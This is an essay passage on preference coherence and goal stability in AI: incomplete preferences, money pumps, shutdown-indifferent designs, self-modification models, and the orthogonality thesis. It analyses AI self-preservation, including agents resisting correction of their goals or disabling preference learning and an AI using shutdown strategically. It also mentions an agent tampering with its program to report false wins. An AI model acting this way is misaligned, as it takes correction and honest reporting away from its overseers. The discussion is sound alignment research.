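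A small improvement distinguishes a gap in preferences from indifference. If the buyer were indifferent between mushroom and anchovy, anything better than mushroom would also be better than anchovy. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. She may have no preference, and may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. She will pick something if she has to, which is why revealed preference theory treats every ranking as complete. Thornley replies that she may be picking arbitrarily. Repeated choices, with and without the dollar, would show that she is not indifferent.

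### A loss that the buyer can avoid

The buyer has a pepperoni pizza. A seller offers to swap it for anchovy, and since she has no preference between the two, she may accept. The seller then offers mushroom for the anchovy, and she may accept again. If she makes both trades, she ends up with mushroom, even though she likes pepperoni better and could have kept it.

Ruth Chang suggested a case of this form in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument for a requirement of rationality as one showing that someone who violates the requirement, but is otherwise rational, would in some situation pay for what she could have kept for free. She would do so even though she knew in advance which choices she would face. The traveller preferred each of her taxi rides to staying put, but the buyer could accept or refuse either swap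 without acting against any of her preferences.

Thornley proposes a policy, the Caprice Rule, that makes her refuse when she needs to. It has two parts:

- Rule out a sequence of trades if another available sequence has a result that all your utility functions rank at least as high and at least one ranks higher.
- Choose arbitrarily among the sequences that are left.

The buyer's trades can end in pepperoni (scoring 2 on D and 3 on J), anchovy (3 and 1) or mushroom (1 and 2). Pepperoni scores higher than mushroom on both functions, so the rule forbids her from swapping pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom. She may keep the pepperoni or swap it for anchovy, but after that swap she must refuse mushroom, which she could have accepted if she had started with anchovy.

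Now suppose the buyer starts with mushroom and can trade it for anchovy, then trade the anchovy for pepperoni. If she trades only for what she prefers, she will refuse the anchovy and never get the pepperoni. Under the Caprice Rule, she cannot keep the mushroom, so she takes the anchovy and may then trade it for pepperoni.

The traveller's rule against going in circles made her refuse a ride she wanted. Thornley argues that the buyer never has to act against a preference in this way, provided that she knows which trades are coming, can predict her own later choices and has transitive preferences where she has any. If the buyer's rule excludes an option because she turned down something better, it also excludes anything she likes less than that option, since that is also worse than what she turned down. The rule therefore never makes her give up one option for another that she likes less.

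### What the theorems assume

Thornley reviewed the theorems that writers on AI safety usually cite for the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or pursue dominated strategies, and found that none establishes it. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey have no premises or conclusions about losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

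Gustafsson offers money-pump arguments for completeness and the other axioms, but his arguments for the others assume completeness, so they fail if his argument for completeness does. Bales thought completeness was probably safe, but the Caprice Rule seems a good answer to him, at least for an agent that can foresee the trades.

One critic on the forum replied that an agent following the rule does have complete preferences, but over histories. Thornley agreed that one can always redescribe the objects of preference so that the axioms hold. This is the same construction Shah used for the twitching robot, and it gives us no prediction about toppings. Another commenter suggested that the rule gradually completes the agent's preferences, since each arbitrary choice commits the agent a little further. Thornley partly agreed, but answered that the agent would have to face a very wide range of choices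 before its preferences became complete, which might take a long time or never happen.

### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth had earlier defended incomplete preferences. In *Why Subagents?*, written four years before the post with Lorell, he modelled an agent as a committee in which every member has a complete utility function and can veto any trade. The committee's preferences have a gap wherever its members disagree. Nobody can lead it through a circle of trades, because it accepts a trade only if the trade suits every member. Wentworth argued that any preferences over a finite set of options can be modelled this way, as long as they contain no cycles.

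Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Each trader may have a utility function, but what the market will buy depends on which traders hold the money, and they will not agree to give it away. The market can therefore have different holdings at the same prices, depending on its past. He concluded that a market could be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function.

Nate Soares changed John Wentworth's mind, and recounts their conversation in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. As Wentworth and Lorell report the argument, committee members can sign contracts as well as trade, and they have a reason to sign ones that make their joint preferences complete.

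In the example, David and John each have their own utility function and have to share a pizza. They start with plain cheese and receive three offers to swap their current topping for a random one. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new topping. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Together, these vetoes block a route from mushroom to pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. So John might give up his veto on the first move if David gives up his on the second.

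Suppose each offer is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. With both vetoes in place, they end up with mushroom if the first offer is mushroom and the next two are each mushroom or anchovy. The probability is 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 4 in 64. If John gives up his veto, they end up with mushroom only when all three offers are mushroom, which has a probability of 1 in 64. The table gives the chances out of 64 for each final topping, and each man's average utility.

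| Agreement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 4 | 14 | 9 | 37 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Only John gives his up | 1 | 13 | 13 | 37 | 3.34 | 3.16 |
| Both give theirs up | 1 | 19 | 7 | 37 | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| John gives his up, David does so with probability 2/3 | 1 | 17 | 9 | 37 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

Wentworth and Lorell use a random draw to make sure that neither member loses. If both men give up their vetoes, the chance of anchovy falls from 9 in 64 to 7 in 64, which could be a bad deal for David if he cared more about anchovy. If only John gives his up, it rises to 13 in 64. In their contract, John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability q, settled by a draw when they sign. The chance of anchovy is then 13 − 6q in 64, which equals the original 9 in 64 when q is 2/3. At that value, the contract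 only moves 3 chances in 64 from mushroom to pepperoni, so it suits any two people who rank the toppings as David and John do.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and ranks neither against a third. If no three options fit this pattern, they show that we can treat the remaining gaps as ties and represent the agent's preferences with a utility function. For example, if David keeps his veto after the draw, pepperoni and anchovy are tied above mushroom. They conclude that only a utility maximiser avoids dominated strategies.

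They offer this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof. It requires David and John to agree about which offers are likely, since otherwise there may be no probabilities that both find attractive. It also requires that bargaining not break down. One commenter pointed out that contracts can be expensive, and that people with private information cannot always reach an efficient bargain. The argument also completes only a ranking of toppings, not a full set of preferences over gambles.

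### Whose ranking the contract creates

This model takes David's and John's utility functions as inputs and produces the committee's utility function. Wentworth and Lorell's argument that an agent will have a utility function therefore treats the agent's preferences as endogenous. This raises the question of what the new function represents.

It does not represent either man's tastes, and it cannot be worked out from them. Both men do at least as well as under the vetoes for any q between 5/12 and 1. At 5/12, David gets all of the gain. At 1, John gains about 0.11 on average and David less than 0.02. The q they agree on depends on how well each of them bargains. If it is below 1, the draw then decides whether the committee prefers pepperoni to anchovy or ranks them equally. So two committees with identical members could sign the same contract and end up with different utility functions.

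A commenter on the post applied a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that limits the committee's possible preferences. If both members and the committee satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the committee is indifferent whenever both members are, the committee's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. This sum can be written as J + tD, where J and D are John's and David's utility functions and t is David's weight relative to John's. The committee always ranks sausage first and cheese last. If t is below 1/2, it adopts John's ranking of the other three toppings, and if t is above 2, it adopts David's. If t is between 1/2 and 2, it ranks them pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom, which is neither man's ranking.

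The theorem does not fix t. Setting it to 1 is not neutral, because doubling all David's numbers would double his influence without changing his preferences. An engineer who wanted to know the committee's *correct* utility function would need a standard of fairness between David and John, which cannot be derived from their preferences.

### A far-sighted designer and a short-sighted buyer

David and John look ahead when they sign the contract, but when they trade they accept only immediate improvements. Wentworth and Lorell call this inconsistent myopia and admit that it is odd, but argue that it is realistic if a designer, evolution or a training process sets an agent's preferences beforehand. Alternatively, David and John could value each pizza by what they might later trade it for, which would make them far-sighted throughout.

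Thornley thinks the oddity changes what the argument proves. If the buyer can foresee later trades, she can already get the pepperoni by following the Caprice Rule. If she cannot, she never learns that pepperoni was available, so missing it gives her no reason to change her preferences. The argument then shows only that a far-sighted optimiser can improve a short-sighted agent's results by choosing the agent's preferences for it. Thornley considers this an interesting result, but it does not support the usual coherence argument, in which the agent itself recognises that incoherence makes it worse off.

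I think he is right, and another of his examples shows that the new preferences may have little to do with the options they rank. Suppose a designer has to decide how a short-sighted buyer will choose between mushroom and anchovy, which she does not rank. She will meet one of two sellers. One lets anyone who takes the anchovy exchange it for an improved mushroom pizza. The other lets anyone who takes the mushroom exchange it for an improved anchovy pizza. If the two sellers are equally likely, she misses an improvement half the time, whichever topping the designer makes her prefer. If the first seller is 60% likely, making her prefer anchovy cuts that risk to 40%. If the second seller is 60% likely, the designer should make her prefer mushroom. Her preference would then be based on the designer's forecast about sellers, though she would experience it as a taste in pizza.

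Wentworth replied that foresight is not enough for the Caprice Rule, because a real agent rarely knows which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered that the agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose the buyer has mushroom, is offered anchovy, and thinks there is an even chance that she can later exchange the anchovy for pepperoni. If she plans to make that exchange and averages the utilities, taking the anchovy is worth 2.5 on D, against 1 for the mushroom, and 2 on J, the same as the mushroom. Under the rule, she must therefore take it. If the chance of pepperoni is only a quarter, the anchovy is worth 1.5 on J, less than the mushroom, so she may keep the mushroom.

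Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, objected that keeping the mushroom is still a mistake. If the pepperoni offer comes, she will have missed something better, and if it does not, she has only avoided a pizza that she does not rank below mushroom. So keeping the mushroom can turn out worse but never better. Thornley's answer is that a principle forbidding such choices would produce circular preferences. Suppose a dollar either way does not settle the buyer's choice between mushroom and anchovy. By Gillen's principle:

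- She must prefer anchovy to a coin flip between anchovy minus a dollar and mushroom plus a dollar.
- She must prefer that coin flip to mushroom.
- She must prefer mushroom to a coin flip between mushroom minus a dollar and anchovy plus a dollar.
- She must prefer that second coin flip to anchovy, which is where she started.

This seems decisive against the principle, which was meant to protect her from exactly this kind of incoherence.

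### One plan or many

In September 2024 Gillen discussed the question with Tan Zhi-Xuan, an AI researcher who had just published a paper with colleagues drawing on Thornley's argument. Gillen held that an agent following Thornley's rule should complete its preferences if it had the chance and could also adjust the probabilities of its own future decisions. Zhi-Xuan did not accept that an agent should assign probabilities to its own decisions, and argued that it could instead plan in advance to end up with anchovy or pepperoni.

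Zhi-Xuan had also described a case in which no contract could fill the gap. Suppose John and David, as a pair, prefer John alive and David dead to John imprisoned and David dead, but do not rank either outcome against John dead and David alive. A contract like the pizza one would require them to move to the outcome in which John is dead and then bring him back to life. Wentworth agreed that his argument may not hold when one of the trades has no chance of happening, but added that the missing preference would then never affect a trade.

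Gillen later withdrew his claim that the Caprice Rule would sometimes leave the buyer with mushroom when she could have had pepperoni. The rule does not do this, so she gains nothing by completing her preferences. But he still objected that a buyer who picks a plan at the start and sticks to it looks, in a single run, exactly like a buyer with complete preferences. If designers would be happy with any of several complete rankings, they could choose one and build it in.

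Sami Petersen had studied a closely related rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His agent picks any currently acceptable plan that was not previously worse than another currently acceptable plan. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, for several styles of planning and with or without uncertainty. He also finds that repeated choices can gradually shrink the set of options the agent finds acceptable only if new options appear, and that this shrinkage has a permanent limit, which depends on how many mutually unranked options there are.

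Wentworth was not satisfied, because he thought the agent did all the completing of its preferences when it first picked a plan. For practical purposes, he cared about what the agent does, not which other plans it would have found acceptable. Petersen replied that no complete ranking predicts what the agent will do next. Offered pepperoni, mushroom or anchovy, the buyer might take anchovy today and pepperoni tomorrow. If we treat the two as tied, we will predict that she always takes anchovy plus a dollar over pepperoni, but she may not.

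Both sides are partly right. If the buyer can randomise, and judges each plan by its expected utility on D and on J, then any plan the Caprice Rule allows maximises some weighted sum of the two functions. Each run of her behaviour therefore looks like that of a utility maximiser, as Gillen says. But the weights can differ between runs for no reason, and when they do, no single function fits all the runs. This matters more for a shopper, who makes thousands of separate choices, than for an AI that made one plan for its entire future, because the AI would have only one run to observe.

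### Gaps that an agent has no reason to defend

Thornley is interested in gaps because he wants to know how to build a useful AI that will neither prevent people from shutting it down nor try to get itself shut down. He proposes an AI that has preferences among outcomes with the same shutdown time but none between outcomes with different shutdown times. Such an AI should not spend resources to change when the shutdown button is pressed. If Wentworth and Lorell are right that agents tend to fill their gaps, this AI will tend to develop preferences between outcomes with different shutdown times.

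Gillen gave Zhi-Xuan an example of a problem that arises even if the gap in an AI's preferences is never filled. An AI has a 90% chance of good luck and a 10% chance of bad luck. It prefers the lucky result to the unlucky one but does not rank either against being shut down. Suppose it triggers its own shutdown half the time, whatever its luck. It then gets the lucky result 45% of the time, the unlucky result 5% and shutdown 50%. It can do better by always shutting down after bad luck and shutting down 44.4% of the time after good luck. It then gets the lucky result 50% of the time, shutdown 50% and never the unlucky result. Shutdown is no more frequent than before, but the AI now uses it to avoid the result it likes less. Zhi-Xuan pointed out that Thornley had already listed such cases as a limitation of his proposal.

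Thornley also worries more generally that the gaps might not last. An agent that prefers pepperoni to mushroom has a reason to resist having that preference reversed, because it would then choose mushroom, which it now considers worse. But the buyer does not rank anchovy and mushroom. If someone gave her a preference for anchovy, she would choose it over mushroom, which she already had no objection to doing, so her present preferences give her no reason to keep the gap. Thornley calls this a serious limitation. He has considered training an AI to want to keep its current pattern of preferences, including the gaps, but says he would not want to rely on that.

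## An agent that can rewrite its own goal

An agent that prefers pepperoni to mushroom has a reason to stop anyone from reversing that preference. In 2008 Omohundro applied the same reasoning to an agent's whole utility function. A self-improving system can change any part of itself, including its utility function, but with a different function it would do less to maximise its current one. He concluded that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions from modification.

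*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that someone wants to alter so that it also plays checkers. The robot resists because it would play less chess. Suppose it has time for ten games a day and would split them evenly between chess and checkers after the change. The change would cut its daily score from ten to five under its present utility function, which counts only chess. Under the new function, which counts both games equally, it would score ten either way. The robot therefore has a reason to object only if it judges the change by its present function.

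Omohundro allows for a few exceptions. A system that has become very poor might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. But in these cases the system still judges the change by its old goals, and accepts it to preserve what it can of them.

The argument also assumes that the robot already has a definite utility function. In his conference talk, Omohundro described an earlier stage, in which a player wants to play both chess and checkers and has to decide how to weigh them. He expected the player to decide by adopting a utility function. Until it does, it has no complete function to protect, and the argument for goal preservation gives no reason to favour one set of weights over another.

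### Three ways to judge a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step the agent acts in the world, for example by making a chess move, and also selects its utility function for the next step, which can be its present one or any other. The model deliberately exaggerates how much a real system could change itself, because an agent that leaves its goal alone when it can change anything should also do so when it can change less.

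Their chess player submits its moves as text and receives a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it submit a command instead, which replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Whether it uses the command depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

- Hedonistic: E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]. The agent judges each step by whatever function it will have after that step.
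- Ignorant: E[uₜ + γVₜ(π)]. The agent judges the whole future by its present function, and assumes that it will go on acting by its present policy.
- Realistic: E[uₜ + γVₜ(πₜ₊₁)]. The agent judges the whole future by its present function, and predicts correctly that it will act by the policy it installs.

Here E is the expected value, uₜ is the current utility function and uₜ₊₁ is the one the agent selects. V is the value of everything that comes later, π is the current policy and πₜ₊₁ is the next one. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps.

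Suppose the agent plays one game a day, a win is worth 1, and γ is 0.9, so the weights of all the days add up to ten. While the agent cares about winning, it wins 80% of its games. With the constant function, it no longer cares which moves it makes, and it wins 10%. The agent has already found a good move for today.

| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of installing the constant function | Decision |
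|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 | Keeps its function |

The ignorant agent's indifference is dangerous. If the command came with a hint that raised today's chance of winning to 85%, the ignorant agent would value it at 0.85 + 7.2 = 8.05 and submit it, then lose most of its games from tomorrow on. The realistic agent would value the same offer at 1.75 and refuse.

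Everitt and colleagues prove that these results are general. Installing the constant function is optimal for the hedonistic agent, and the ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will also choose optimally by the original function, at least in the situations the agent reaches. It may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Bill Hibbard had proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, but his proof did not rule out other optimal policies that do damage.

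To keep a stable goal, an agent must foresee what a rewrite will do and judge the result by the utility function it has before the rewrite. Foresight alone is not enough, because a hedonistic agent with the realistic agent's accurate predictions still compares 10 with 8 and installs the constant function. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem about hedonistic agents also holds for this variant.

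The second requirement is part of the definition of a realistic agent, so the theorem does not show that a rational agent must meet it. Maximising expected utility does not imply the requirement either, because all three agents maximise an expected sum of utilities. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function and call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well. They also think that an agent built to optimise its utility at every step, as in reinforcement learning, will have an incentive to modify itself. A designer who wants a stable goal therefore has to build in the right way of judging the future.

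Stability also has drawbacks. If the designers got the original utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also resist learning. Suppose an assistant's function favours serving tea, and its designers have arranged for one that favours coffee to replace it if the owner turns out to like coffee. The assistant judges this arrangement by the tea function, and finding out what she likes can only lead to less tea, so it would switch the arrangement off.

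The assistant would behave differently if its utility function favoured serving whatever the owner likes. If it thought there was a 60% chance that she likes tea, pouring tea without asking would be worth 0.6 and asking first would be worth 1. It would therefore ask, but her answer would change only its beliefs and leave this wider function fixed. The theorem concerns changes to the agent's utility function, so a chess player whose function is fixed might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

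### Why training would produce a fixed goal

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked why discussions of AI safety take a fixed goal for granted. In the usual picture, an AI has a single terminal goal, which it pursues for its own sake, and an outer layer, which nostalgebraist called a wrapper, that directs everything else towards that goal. The wrapper may contain abilities with their own objectives, such as winning at chess or finding proofs, but nothing the AI learns by using them can change the terminal goal.

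Nostalgebraist accepted that an agent with a wrapper will protect its goal, but objected that this doesn't explain why training or evolution would produce such an agent. Coherence arguments don't explain it either, because they only require preferences to be consistent at a single time. An agent could satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms on Monday and again on Tuesday, even if its utilities changed overnight.

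Humans are nostalgebraist's main evidence. They became far more capable than other apes, yet their goals change over a lifetime and they often welcome the change. There is no sign that humans are closer to having a wrapper than other apes are, or that their abilities depend on one. In a later essay, nostalgebraist described a child who loves spaceships at eight, studies astronautical engineering at eighteen and works in theoretical physics at thirty. With a wrapper, this person would permanently use their adult abilities to pursue the idea of a spaceship they had at eight.

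The comparison shows that human-level general intelligence doesn't need a fixed goal. But it is weaker evidence about systems that can edit themselves, because humans have only crude ways to alter their own brains. We don't know how many eight-year-olds would have made their interest in spaceships permanent if they could.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that goals may well start off unstable. Some process, perhaps training, evolution or the agent's changes to itself, then makes them more stable, because a system that keeps steering in one direction has more effect on the world. He imagined Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants quite different things. Once human-Alice is strong enough, she will want to chain up the werewolf or find a cure. Or the two might agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal, so that they stop undoing each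 other's work. Alice can want stability without having a lasting goal, because both versions of her would like *some* goal to be permanent, though they disagree about which.

This is the best answer to nostalgebraist, because it explains how an agent without a fixed goal could acquire one. But it still assumes that each version of Alice judges the future as a realistic agent would. If human-Alice judged full-moon nights by how much the werewolf would enjoy them, she would not use the chain. The strength of her motive also depends on how badly the two sets of wishes conflict. An engineering student who used to love spaceships as a child has little reason to regret the change, and the child might not have minded the prospect of it.

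If Alice and the werewolf strike a bargain, its terms will depend on which of them can do more damage to the other, just as the terms of David and John's pizza contract depended on how well each man bargained. The resulting goal might be permanent, but it would be a product of the conflict. We could not predict what the goal would be just from knowing that the agent would end up with a fixed one.

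Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, expects a learning system to have a range of values rather than one goal at any time, each more active in some situations than in others, because training strengthens whatever computations were useful in the situations it included. In a new kind of situation, the system's existing values may give it a reason to acquire another. Pope's example is a person who believes in being nice and in not stealing or killing, and who has to decide which charity to support. Those values don't help her much with this choice, so she considers classical utilitarianism, the view that one should produce the greatest total happiness. It works well for choosing charities but also has implications about stealing and killing. She looks for conflicts with her older values, and wherever she finds one, she amends utilitarianism, restricts it to other matters or gives it up.

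According to Pope, a change of goals can be a success by the standards of the earlier goals. Omohundro's chess robot could not benefit from such a change, because its utility function already ranked every outcome, but someone whose preferences have gaps can fill one without giving up anything she wanted. Pope disagrees with Bensinger less than it seems, because he also thinks that a system of several values, if each were pursued intelligently enough, would settle on a joint policy that makes the whole system act as though it had a utility function.

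Another participant defended fixed goals as a simplification. They argued that a mind whose goals changed would still seek money, information and other things that are useful for most purposes, and that it is easier to prove things about a mind with fixed goals. This is a reasonable defence of a model, but it isn't evidence that real systems will have fixed goals. A later reader thought the pull towards a fixed goal would be tiny compared with the influence of the training data, and remarked that the same argument would make humans automatically strategic, which they are not. That seems a fair test of how strong the pull is in humans, but experiments on trained models are needed to settle how strong it is in them.

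### Paying on Monday and again on Tuesday

Rationality might still require a fixed goal if an agent that changed its goals would inevitably waste resources. Suppose an agent owns B. On Monday it pays $1 to swap B for A, and on Tuesday it pays $1 to swap back. Like the traveller after her taxi rides, it has what it started with but is poorer, in this case by $2. But the traveller held all three of her circular preferences at once, whereas this agent has a consistent ranking on each day.

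The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that serves one's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them. The agent's concerns differ between Monday and Tuesday, so we have to specify which day's concerns the trades serve badly. Suppose the agent values A at $5 more than B on Monday, and B at $3 more than A on Tuesday. On both days, it cares only about what it ends up with. On Monday, it can pay another dollar for a lock that prevents Tuesday's exchange. The table gives the dollar value of each course of action relative to doing nothing.

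| Course of action | Result | By Monday's preferences | By Tuesday's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | B, $0 spent | 0 | 0 |
| Buy A, then change back | B, $2 spent | −2 | −2 |
| Buy A and keep it | A, $1 spent | +4 | −4 |
| Buy A and the lock | A, $2 spent | +3 | −5 |

Buying A and changing back is worse than doing nothing by both days' preferences, so the agent has lost something. But each choice was reasonable given the agent's preferences and expectations that day. On Monday it hoped to gain $4, and would have if its preferences had lasted. On Tuesday it could no longer do nothing, and losing $2 was better than losing $4. If the agent made a mistake, it was failing to foresee on Monday that its preferences would change. And if it also cares about what it has on Monday, it may have made no mistake, like the tourist who paid to fly to Paris and back.

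The economist Robert Strotz (1955) analysed conflicts of this kind in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He considered a person who plans his spending over many years and can revise the plan at any time. The person weights future pleasures by how far away they are. Suppose he gives a weight of 1 to a pleasure today, 0.6 to one tomorrow and 0.5 to one the day after. On Monday he can plan for a treat worth 10 on Tuesday or one worth 13 on Wednesday. They are worth 6 and 6.5 to him on Monday, so he plans to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 10 and 7.8, so he takes the earlier treat.

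Nothing unexpected has happened to him between the two days. His weights have simply moved forward with the date. Strotz proved that such a person will always keep to his plans only if the weights shrink at a constant rate, so that a pleasure t days away has weight

λ(t) = kᵗ.

With k = 0.8, the two treats are worth 8 and 8.32 on Monday and 10 and 10.4 on Tuesday, and he waits both times.

Strotz did not consider a man irrational for changing his mind, since he thought it irrational to stick to a plan that is no longer the best merely because it once was. To be rational, the man need only take into account the coming conflict between his present and later preferences. He can bind himself in advance, as people do when they join a savings club that pays poor interest, or he can rule out any plan he knows he will abandon and choose the best of the rest. Strotz himself chose to spread his salary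 over twelve months rather than nine, though he could have used the interest.

In the trading example, the agent binds itself by buying the lock, which is worth $3 by Monday's preferences. If there is no lock, an agent that anticipates its choices on Tuesday does nothing. Economists call an agent sophisticated if it anticipates its later choices and naive if it follows Monday's best plan, assuming it will stick to it. The naive agent buys A and loses $2.

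According to Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, economists first studied inconsistent choices over time as a problem of preferences that change exogenously. Peter Hammond generalised the analysis in 1976 and 1977, still leaving out risk. So preferences can change and still be treated as given, if the model takes later preferences as inputs, just as it does earlier ones.

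Changes in taste can also be hard to detect from behaviour. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which naive and sophisticated agents with changing tastes choose the same plan and never revise it. A fixed utility function then represents the plan, so an observer who fitted that function to the agent's spending would have no reason to suspect that the agent's tastes were changing.

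Buying the lock protects Monday's preferences, as Omohundro expects an AI to protect its utility function. It is a good choice by Monday's preferences but the worst option in the table by Tuesday's, so a third party who wanted to help the agent would have to decide which day's preferences to serve. Strotz thought the idea of letting the consumer decide had no meaning in such cases, because a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". He compared them to brothers who take turns controlling a family estate. In practice, he suggested trusting a person's judgement about how to divide his money between distant dates, since he has no special stake in either, and distrusting it where the near future is involved.

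Strotz supposed that most people are born favouring immediate rewards, and that parents and society teach them to behave as if they discounted the future at a constant rate. In some people, this training changes their tastes. Others learn only to act consistently, and their original tastes come out in binges and extravagances. Training a machine to pursue one goal steadily could likewise change its preferences or only teach it to act consistently, and good behaviour during training may not show which has happened.

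An agent can change its goals without being irrational. It wastes money if it could have foreseen the change, didn't take it into account, and can undo its earlier actions. An agent that foresees the change has a reason to prevent it only if the outcome should be judged by its current preferences.

### Any goal, at any level of intelligence

If intelligent agents tend to keep their goals, the goals they start with matter a great deal. The orthogonality thesis claims that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so intelligence need not lead an AI to good goals. Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of the thesis, usually using the example of an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible.

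The weak form of the orthogonality thesis is that if a goal is achievable, an agent that pursues it is possible. The strong form adds that this agent need not be convoluted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself. On this view, building a mind that wants paperclips adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to make them. Both forms concern what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, not how likely a training run or a contest between AI systems is to produce an agent with a given goal.

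Everitt and colleagues' theorem supports the weak form, at least for idealised agents. It holds for any initial utility function, so a realistic agent that starts out wanting paperclips will keep wanting them however well it understands itself. But the theorem takes the initial function as given and doesn't explain where it comes from.

Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, objected that people defend the orthogonality thesis in a form that is true but useless, and then use it in a form that is useful but implausible. He asked whether arbitrarily powerful agents could have circular preferences. Defenders had told him no, because circular preferences do not count as goals. But then a better understanding of intelligence may exclude other goals too, and if "goal" means whatever a powerful agent can have, the thesis is true by definition. He also considered the argument that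 there are so many possible minds that one of them must have any goal you like. He compared it to arguing that there are so many whole numbers that one of them must have two different prime factorisations, when in fact none does.

Yudkowsky replied that the number of possible minds was only an early argument, meant to unsettle people who assume that every AI will want the same thing. The more possible AIs there are, he said, the more chances there are for one to have a given property or to be an exception to a general claim. The later arguments, which include the stability of goals under self-modification, do not support circular preferences, and this answers the charge that the case for orthogonality proves too much. Geraschenko was still not satisfied, because he wanted to know about the agents people should care about, and the existence of one strange mind among the possible ones is little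 evidence about those agents.

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor, who used to work on AI alignment with Yudkowsky's institute, rejects both the strong form and the opposite view, that all minds converge on the same goals as they become more intelligent. In her view, a real agent does not divide neatly into fixed values and improving beliefs, because some of its thinking belongs to both. An agent that learns more may replace the concepts in which it framed its goal. In one of Geraschenko's examples, an AI that wants to maximise phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, will eventually discover that there isn't any, and its old goal does not determine what it should do next.

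If Taylor is right, an agent's preferences are not separate from its beliefs, and there may be no sharp line between learning something and rewriting a goal. Everitt and colleagues' model avoids the problem because its utility functions score histories of actions and observations, which no discovery can make obsolete, but few goals that people care about take that form. A defender of the strong thesis could reply that the designer should also specify how to translate the goal into new concepts. That may be possible, but the goal would then be much more complicated than "make paperclips", and the thesis would survive because the difficulty of translation now counts as part of the goal.

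The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a different argument against the thesis. It accepts that strange minds are possible, but argues that among agents that have to survive, improve themselves and compete, those whose goals directly involve intelligence, keeping options open and understanding the world will have an advantage over those that want something like paperclips. If so, a goal that training happened to produce would not last, because it would change as the agent's understanding grew or because the agent would lose to others.

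One reader replied that this is no objection to orthogonality in either form, because the thesis is about how difficult it is to build a mind for a given goal from scratch. Competition makes some goals more likely than others, but in a universe without competitors, a skilled designer could still build the paperclip maker. The strong form may have exceptions even as a claim about design. The same reader was unsure whether it holds for an agent meant to fill the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is a prime number, since the false belief might cause more trouble than its brief description suggests.

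The author answered that the pressure would remain without competitors, because an agent that controlled everything would still have to deal with errors, distance, hostile physics and conflicts among its own parts. Rome and the British Empire dominated their worlds and either changed or fell apart. These are loose comparisons, because an empire consists of people with their own goals, and no one could build it to keep a single goal. Another reader asked whether permanent control might be easier than the essay assumes, since the largest organisations have controlled a growing share of the world's resources over time.

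The reply about possible designs successfully defends the thesis, but the thesis then cannot support a prediction that trained AI systems will have arbitrary goals, because training is a search and not a free choice among designs. The essay does address that prediction, but its argument is weaker than it looks because an agent that wants paperclips can value intelligence as a means. Suppose a rival that cares only about growth reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the paperclip maker spends a hundredth of its returns on paperclips and grows by 9.9%. After a century, the rival is less than 10% larger. A more patient paperclip maker would also reinvest everything, and start making paperclips once it faced no more threats. Selection would then favour patience and competence in both agents, with little effect on their final goals.

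## A recommender system that changes what its users want

An assistant meant to serve its owner's tastes can ask her whether she prefers tea or coffee, and her answer changes only the assistant's beliefs. This works if her taste is settled before the assistant asks. The designers of a recommender system, which picks a user's next video or post, also want it to serve the user's tastes, but a month of its recommendations could change those tastes.

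### A robot that learns a fixed reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard model of a machine that learns what someone wants. It is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The game consists of:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
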